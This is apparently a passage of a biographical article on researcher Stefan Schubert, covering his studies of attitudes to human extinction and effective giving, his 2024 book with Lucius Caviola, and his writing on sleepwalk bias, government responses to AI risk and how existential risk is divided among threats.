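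After the reminder, half of the British participants and 61 per cent of the Americans still chose the gap between no catastrophe and 80 per cent. Some of them may simply hold different values. In the preliminary survey, people were close to neutral on whether bringing a happy person into existence makes the world better (an average of 4.45 on a seven-point scale). Someone who doubts that it does could think about the lost future at length and still not consider it a great loss.

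People in the preliminary survey thought the future would be about as good as the present, so those who read the utopia version were judging a much better future than the one they expected. They also read that humanity would recover, which the control version did not mention. A participant who doubts that civilisation could survive the loss of 80 per cent of its people has good reason to think that most of the future would already be lost.

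This doubt is reasonable. Standard population models do not guarantee a recovery, according to Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden in *Summary thread*, a forum page where contributors to a volume on longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority) present their chapters. The utopia version may therefore have worked partly by removing that doubt. Separating the two effects would require a version in which recovery is certain but leads to a world no better than ours.

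Later experiments make it harder to attribute people's neglect of extinction simply to inattention. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rank eight social issues. Extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before prevention became society's highest priority.

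In an experiment with 1,000 participants, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold. They first asked half of the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority. This cut the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Yet these participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. A 10-to-15-minute course on multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change people's priorities either.

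A person can find extinction uniquely bad and still want the government to prioritize spending on hospitals. But if people had merely forgotten to consider the stakes, these exercises should have changed some of their priorities. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* also points to a lasting attitude. Across 15 studies, participants showed less moral concern for future generations than for present-day groups that already receive little concern. Schubert's results support the claim that many people overlook the future, but they give much weaker support to the idea that most people would agree with Parfit if they thought about it.

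### Why donors ignore effectiveness

Schubert and Caviola also asked why most donations do not go to the charities that help most, even though the large sums people give suggest that they want to help. In a talk on the research, *Psychology of Effective Altruism* (2018), Schubert gave two possible explanations. Donors may not know how to give effectively, or they may want something else from giving, such as a pleasant feeling or a good reputation. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The psychology of (in)effective altruism*, call these epistemic and motivational obstacles.

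Donors know little about how much charities differ in effectiveness. Schubert and Caviola asked people how much more effective the most effective charity is than an average one, and the median answer was 1.5 times. Spencer Greenberg, Schubert's partner on the Political Bias Test, had found 1.6 in a pilot study. In a survey the team published in 2020, experts put the difference at 100 times or more. By the public's estimate, a donor who picks an average charity does a third less good than she could have, compared with at least 99 per cent less by the experts' estimate.

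Schubert and Caviola tested whether telling people how much charities differ in effectiveness changes how they give. They asked participants how they would divide $100 between the most effective charity and an average one. Four groups were told how much more effective the best charity was, with figures ranging from 1.05 to 100 times, and a fifth group received no figure. Participants who were told "100 times" still gave about $30 to the average charity, though the researchers had expected them to give almost everything to the best one. That $30 would do as much good as 30 cents given to the best charity.

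Schubert told his audience that this surprised him. He suggested that people may have a strong preference for splitting their donations, or may be insensitive to large numbers. These were early results, and Schubert and Caviola's later book, *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024), is a little more positive. It reports that information about the differences does make people more inclined to give effectively, but less than one might think, so widespread ignorance explains only part of the problem.

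In the same talk, Schubert described an experiment that tested preferences more directly. The researchers told participants that arthritis research was more effective than cancer research, and a majority still chose to give to cancer research. Ignorance cannot explain this choice unless participants did not believe what they read. Other studies found that people think deliberate donors have worse moral character than donors who give out of spontaneous empathy, so donors who care about their reputation have some reason not to deliberate.

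Yet people do not always disregard effectiveness. In a 2014 experiment by Caviola, Kahane and others, one of two charities had higher administration costs but did more good per dollar. People who saw only one charity viewed it more favourably if it was the one with lower administration costs, probably because it is easy to see that 50 per cent is a lot to spend on administration, but few people know whether saving 100 lives for a million dollars is good value. People who saw both charities favoured the more effective one.

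One way to reconcile this with the cancer experiment is that donors want good value within a cause they care about but do not want to choose the cause on that basis. If so, a website that compares malaria charities would help donors who already care about malaria, but it would not persuade someone whose mother died of cancer to give to malaria prevention.

Insensitivity to numbers has also been hard to change. In a well-known study, people offered about as much to save one group of birds as others offered to save a group ten times as large. Schubert later worked with Caviola and two other researchers on "unit asking", a technique of asking donors what they would give to help one individual before asking about a whole group. In the title of their 2023 paper, they called the work "an unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity".

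### Compatriots in the distant future

Many donors also prefer to help people in their own country. In *Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism*, Schubert, Caviola, Faber and the philosopher Julian Savulescu studied whether this preference weakens when the people who need help live far in the future. The chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Schubert summarised its four studies in *Summary thread*.

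In Study 1, American participants chose between a national charity for other Americans and a global charity for whoever needed the money most. The further in the future the beneficiaries lived, the more people favoured the global charity.

A participant might choose this way because she doubts that the United States will exist in 500 years. In Study 2, the researchers therefore asked some participants to assume that the country would still exist, either 5 or 500 years from now. The effect became somewhat smaller but did not disappear, so doubts about the country's survival explain at most part of it. This check does not rule out the influence of other beliefs about the future, since a participant could still expect the country's citizens in 500 years to have little in common with her or to be too rich to need her money.

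Study 3 found that distance in time also weakens people's preference for their local community and for their family and its descendants. In Study 4, people who put compatriots before foreigners were also more likely to put the living before future people.

Schubert and his co-authors explain the effect by relative distance. Today a foreigner seems much more distant than a compatriot, but when both live 500 years from now, the difference between them seems small compared with the centuries separating us from both. In *Intertemporal Universalism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2026) found a similar pattern when participants divided rewards between strangers. They favoured strangers in the present over strangers at a later date, but hardly distinguished between strangers at different future dates.

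*Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (Imada, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), however, reports two preregistered studies in which people still favoured future generations of their own group. This is compatible with Schubert's result that national loyalty weakens.

Schubert and his co-authors suggest that focusing on the long term might make people more cosmopolitan, though they say their findings cannot establish this. The gap in concern between compatriots and foreigners could narrow because people care more about foreigners or, less hopefully, because they care less about compatriots. A forced choice between two charities cannot show which explanation is right, but *Moral Future-Thinking*, which reports five studies with 1,652 participants, supports the less hopeful one. It found that the bias towards the present is stronger for people who are socially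 close to us, which suggests that concern for them falls more steeply with time.

### *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*

Schubert was no longer at Oxford when he and Caviola brought this research together in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, published by Oxford University Press in 2024. The book's author credit lists him as a researcher at the LSE, as his newsletter did in June 2023, and Caviola as a psychologist at Harvard. Effective Thesis' undated *Attitudes towards Existential Risk* describes his LSE post as a postdoc in moral psychology and experimental philosophy. He had left the LSE by the time he wrote his profile for the Institute for Futures Studies, *Stefan Schubert*, which mentions the book and lists his employer as Effective Altruism Sverige, the movement's Swedish organisation.

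In the book, Schubert and Caviola argue that people are more altruistic than cynics believe but that their intuitions misdirect their help. They trace much of this misdirection to a norm that charity is a matter of personal taste. Most people choose a restaurant by their own preferences and a pension fund by its expected returns, and they see giving as more like choosing a restaurant. Donors also neglect numbers, favour those close to them, dislike abandoning a worthy cause for a better one, and confuse effectiveness with low administration costs.

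Schubert and Caviola propose information, nudges and financial incentives, which can redirect donations without changing anyone's values. They also advise the effective altruism movement to start with the few people who combine effectiveness-focus, one of the virtues they recommend to utilitarians, with "expansive altruism", a willingness to help distant strangers. They think that moral arguments will not persuade everyone but may persuade people who are already sympathetic, and that as this group grows, social norms may slowly change and draw in others. They advise readers who want to practise effective altruism to adopt habits they can sustain.

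In the team's own experiments, people who heard that one charity was 100 times better still gave $30 to the other, which is evidence against relying on information. Recruiting enthusiasts avoids that problem, but most of the money would still go to the same charities unless norms change, and changing norms is the most speculative step in the plan.

The book also compares donors with shoppers, who would never pay $100,000 for a phone they could buy for $1,000. Part of the difference may come from missing feedback rather than from intuitions about charity, since donors rarely see what their money achieved, while shoppers use the phone themselves and soon notice if it is bad. If so, better reporting by charities might help more than the comparison suggests.

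Schubert and Caviola believe that people in rich countries should give priority to distant people in poor countries whenever this does more good, but they accept that not everyone agrees. To those who disagree, they reply that the book explains why people do not choose the most effective ways of helping "regardless of whether that is desirable". This reply works for the explanations in the first half of the book, but the remedies in the second half also depend on the moral premise. A reader who thinks she owes more to her neighbours than to strangers has no reason to want to change that preference.

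## Views on existential risk and AI, and current work

The extinction experiments measured how bad people think the end of humanity would be. Schubert has also written short posts and comments online about how likely it is. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, which he posted on LessWrong in 2016, he argued that people who predict the future often underestimate how much others will do to avert a disaster they see coming. He called this error sleepwalk bias because it amounts to assuming that people will sleepwalk into the disaster.

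### Predictions that assume nobody will act

Schubert's examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. He thought most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard and ingeniously to prevent it.

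He proposed two causes. Extending a trend into the future is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions of what they expect to happen with warnings about what will happen unless somebody acts.

Schubert argued that warning of disaster if nobody acts has limited force, because everyone knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, so it does more to prompt the action that proves it wrong. That may be why people make such predictions.

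Suppose a city has a 40 per cent chance of a serious flood in the next ten years if it leaves its dykes alone, and a 10 per cent chance if it raises them. The council will raise them only if its engineers put the risk above 25 per cent. If they predict 40 per cent, the council raises the dykes and the risk falls to 10. If they predict 10 per cent, the council does nothing and the risk stays at 40. Both forecasts turn out wrong, but the higher one leads the council to reduce the risk.

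*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that cites Schubert's post, recommends conditional predictions as the remedy. The engineers would publish both figures, 40 per cent without the work and 10 per cent with it, and both would remain correct whatever the council decided. The essay applies this to AI, where even people who have thought a lot about the risk of catastrophe give enormously different estimates of it. Some may be assuming strict regulation and heavy spending on safety, while others assume neither. Conditional estimates would show how much of their disagreement is about the technology and how much is about society's response.

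A commenter on the essay agreed with the remedy but pointed out that a single accurate forecast usually exists. If the council spends a little more on dykes for each extra point of predicted risk, the true risk might fall steadily from 40 per cent after a forecast of zero to 10 per cent after a forecast of 40, and a forecast of about 23 per cent would be correct. No forecast is correct if the council acts only above a fixed threshold. The commenter considered such sudden jumps untypical, but they are common in politics, since a parliament either passes a law or does not. Engineers who are unsure where the threshold lies are better off, because the risk as they estimate it again changes gradually with the forecast.

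Schubert argued that people who study existential risk have some reason to worry less if they share the bias. But they have also thought about these questions for a long time, so they may have overcome it or even overcorrected. He warned against reducing efforts in any case, because the stakes are enormous, the problem is neglected, and optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating.

### Disasters that people failed to avert

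Commenters on LessWrong responded with examples of disasters that people had not averted. One listed the First World War, which followed a crisis of more than a month; Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union; the *Titanic*, whose crew failed to fill the lifeboats in over two and a half hours; and the financial crisis of 2008, before which traders trusted the monetary authorities to prevent a recession.

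Schubert asked whether these were cases of sleepwalking or of people wrongly predicting that someone would act. He had claimed only that people on average overestimate how often sleepwalking happens, not that it never happens. The distinction is sound, but the 2008 example still counts against him because the traders' mistake, as the commenter described it, was to expect the authorities to keep them safe.

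Another commenter compared sleepwalk bias to a "law" proposed by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that his own claim was weaker. Sleepwalk bias is one reason to think people are too pessimistic, but stronger reasons on the other side could mean they are too optimistic about existential risk overall.

Some of the criticism of Adams also applies to Schubert. One commenter asked how many of the disasters on Adams's list had been real threats. A predicted disaster may not happen because people prevented it or because it was never going to happen, so a failed prediction is evidence of sleepwalk bias only if the danger was real.

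Another commenter pointed out that testing for the bias requires a representative sample of predictions and warnings, along with their outcomes, which is hard to gather. People can think of examples on both sides, but they disagree about how to classify them. This commenter counted climate change as a disaster that had happened despite the warnings, while someone else disputed that the disaster had happened. Schubert's post contains no representative sample, so sleepwalk bias remains a plausible hypothesis. Even a good sample would provide little evidence about extinction, since nobody would be left to record a failure to prevent it.

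On 24 April 2016 Schubert added a passage, inspired by the comments, on when people really are likely to sleepwalk. They may fail to notice the danger in time because it arrives too fast, is hard to observe or may not occur at all, or because voters care more about immediate concerns. They may also notice it but be unable to act because of conflicts or free-riding, or because the problem is technically harder than they first thought.

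Schubert put climate change under two of these headings, weak salience to voters and free-riding. He listed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, only as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. Many people who worry about AI expect AGI to improve too fast for anyone to react, rival companies and countries to race each other, and making it safe to be very hard technically. If they are right, AI meets nearly all of Schubert's conditions, and sleepwalk bias is a poor reason for optimism about it.

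He also guessed that people distinguish too little between dangers that society is likely to sleepwalk into and other dangers. For any danger, someone might assume a 50 per cent chance that nobody will act in time, when the true figure is 10 per cent for a slow, visible danger and 80 per cent for a sudden, hidden one. They would be too pessimistic about the first and too optimistic about the second. Schubert believed excessive pessimism was more common, and he recommended modelling the likely response to each existential risk separately.

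### Governments and AI

In a forum comment, Schubert remarked that many people in effective altruism and AI risk circles had expected governments to be less involved. The comment links to his Twitter post of 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Schubert wanted more discussion of how governments might get involved, perhaps worked out step by step. He thought it would be good to know whether they would rely on regulations and treaties or go as far as nationalising the industry.

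Barnett (2023) developed the same thought two days later in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, which links to Schubert's 2016 post. Barnett noted that stories about AI catastrophe often assume that humanity will be "asleep at the wheel". He expected substantial regulation by default, and urged effective altruists to work on making it thoughtful and well targeted rather than on ensuring that it happened. One commenter credited Schubert with describing a similar phenomenon years earlier.

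Another commenter objected that the new policies had not "just happened", since people worried about AI had put a huge amount of effort into them. Someone replied in the LessWrong discussion of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that governments had also acted where those people had less influence. China had regulated deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and the European Union had drawn up its AI Act before many people recognised AI as an existential risk. The person replying still thought that concerns about existential risk had shaped key provisions of Biden's order. Governments therefore seem willing to regulate AI without much prompting, but they may not target extinction risks.

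Schubert's claim does not depend on who prompted the action, because the people who raise the alarm are among those who act. The question does matter for Barnett's advice, because if campaigners all concluded that regulation would come anyway and stopped campaigning, it might not come. Barnett answered that moving effort to the problems others are least likely to solve is different from being complacent.

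Governments have since gone further, though the comparison with later events is not Schubert's own. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A California law signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. These governments have acted, but that does not show that their measures are enough.

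In 2023 some people feared that if AI caused no catastrophe within a few years, the public would remember a false alarm and ignore later warnings. In an undated forum comment, Schubert guessed that this "cry wolf" effect would be smaller than one might think. He expected people to pay more attention to how strong AI systems appeared at the time than to whether someone had warned about them before. He added that if humanity had permanently solved the problem by then, accusations of crying wolf would hardly matter by comparison.

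His guess is more plausible for AI, whose progress anyone can see, than for a danger such as a pandemic, which may give no sign of growing between warnings. But fear of the accusation can silence people even if it would do little harm. In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to see them as alarmist and to blame them for wasting society's resources if nothing happened.

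### One large threat or several smaller ones

Schubert has also questioned how people divide existential risk among different threats. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a disjunctive model as one in which any one of several conditions is enough to cause the disaster. Schubert criticised such models in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably from 2026, comparing two imaginary people's beliefs about the next 50 years. Alice gives a single threat a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Bob gives two threats 6 per cent each and two others 5 per cent each. If Bob's threats are independent, the chance of escaping all four is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 80 per cent, so his total risk is also about 20 per cent.

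Schubert finds Alice, who sees one big existential risk, more reasonable than Bob, who sees four. He thinks many people would disagree, because Bob's view seems balanced and humble while Alice's can seem fanatical. He argues that serious existential threats seem to arise rarely, and that it is debatable whether humanity faces even one yet, so evidence of four at once would be surprising. He considers a single big risk unlikely too, but much more credible.

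The argument depends on the hypothesis that the sizes of these risks follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most values are tiny and a few are enormous. Suppose each of ten candidate threats independently has a 1 in 100 chance of posing a risk of at least 5 per cent. With a heavy tail, much larger risks are only somewhat rarer, so the chance of a given candidate posing a risk of at least 20 per cent might be 1 in 400. With a thin tail, the chance might shrink a hundredfold for every further 5 percentage points, to 1 in 100 million at 20 per cent. These invented figures give the following probabilities.

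| Distribution of risks | At least one threat of 20% or more | At least four threats of 5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail | 1 in 40 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Thin tail | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 |

With the heavy tail, a world like Alice's is about 12,000 times as likely as one like Bob's, but with the thin tail it is only one-twentieth as likely, so rarity alone does not favour Alice. Schubert calls the heavy tail plausible but does not defend that claim in his short post.

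Campaigners and researchers have often given similar attention to several unrelated existential threats, which suggests that the threats are about equally large. Schubert thinks that if the near-term existential risk is high, most of it probably comes from AI and possibly synthetic biology, so it is better to emphasise those. His argument doesn't imply that the risk from AI is high.

A shared cause would weaken the argument. Hostility between great powers, for example, could make nuclear war, engineered pandemics and reckless AI development more likely at the same time. The example could include a 1 in 50 chance of a world so hostile that each of the ten candidates has an even chance of posing a risk of at least 5 per cent. In that world, there would be an 83 per cent chance that four or more of them did, which would raise the overall chance of a world like Bob's from 1 in 500,000 to about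 1 in 60. But if the shared cause is AI itself, perhaps because it helps people make biological weapons, several of Bob's threats would largely be the same threat, and Alice would be right to concentrate on it.

Bob can also defend his list without assuming a shared cause. He may agree with Alice that there is one big threat, with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but have no idea which of four candidates it is. He should then give each candidate 5 per cent. His list would express ignorance about which threat is the big one rather than a belief in four medium-sized threats. Schubert's advice to emphasise AI therefore also requires evidence that AI is the most likely candidate.

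### Present posts and *The Update*

Schubert works for Effective Altruism Sverige and is affiliated with the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. His profile there also lists critical thinking and the practical application of utilitarianism among his interests. The Human Podcast's *The Psychology of 'Effective Altruism'* also introduces him as a researcher at Effective Altruism Sverige. The profile and the podcast notes both call the 2024 book recent, so they probably date from 2024 or soon after.

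He also writes *The Update*, a newsletter on current events, long-term trends and topical debates. Its motto is "News that shifts your beliefs", and it had reached 55 issues by May 2026, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. Schubert says it comes out "roughly every other day", which fits the gaps of two or three days between the latest issues listed on Reletter, although the directory labels it a daily.

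Two of those issues, from spring 2026, deal with AI. "AI economics needs to be weird" covers recent debates about the future of AI, and "Will AI drive humans off social media?" is about AI's effect on online discussion. A third reports a study in *Nature* which found that humans have evolved quickly over the past 10,000 years. A fourth corrects the popular claims that women consider 80 per cent of men below average and that 10 per cent of children have a secret father.
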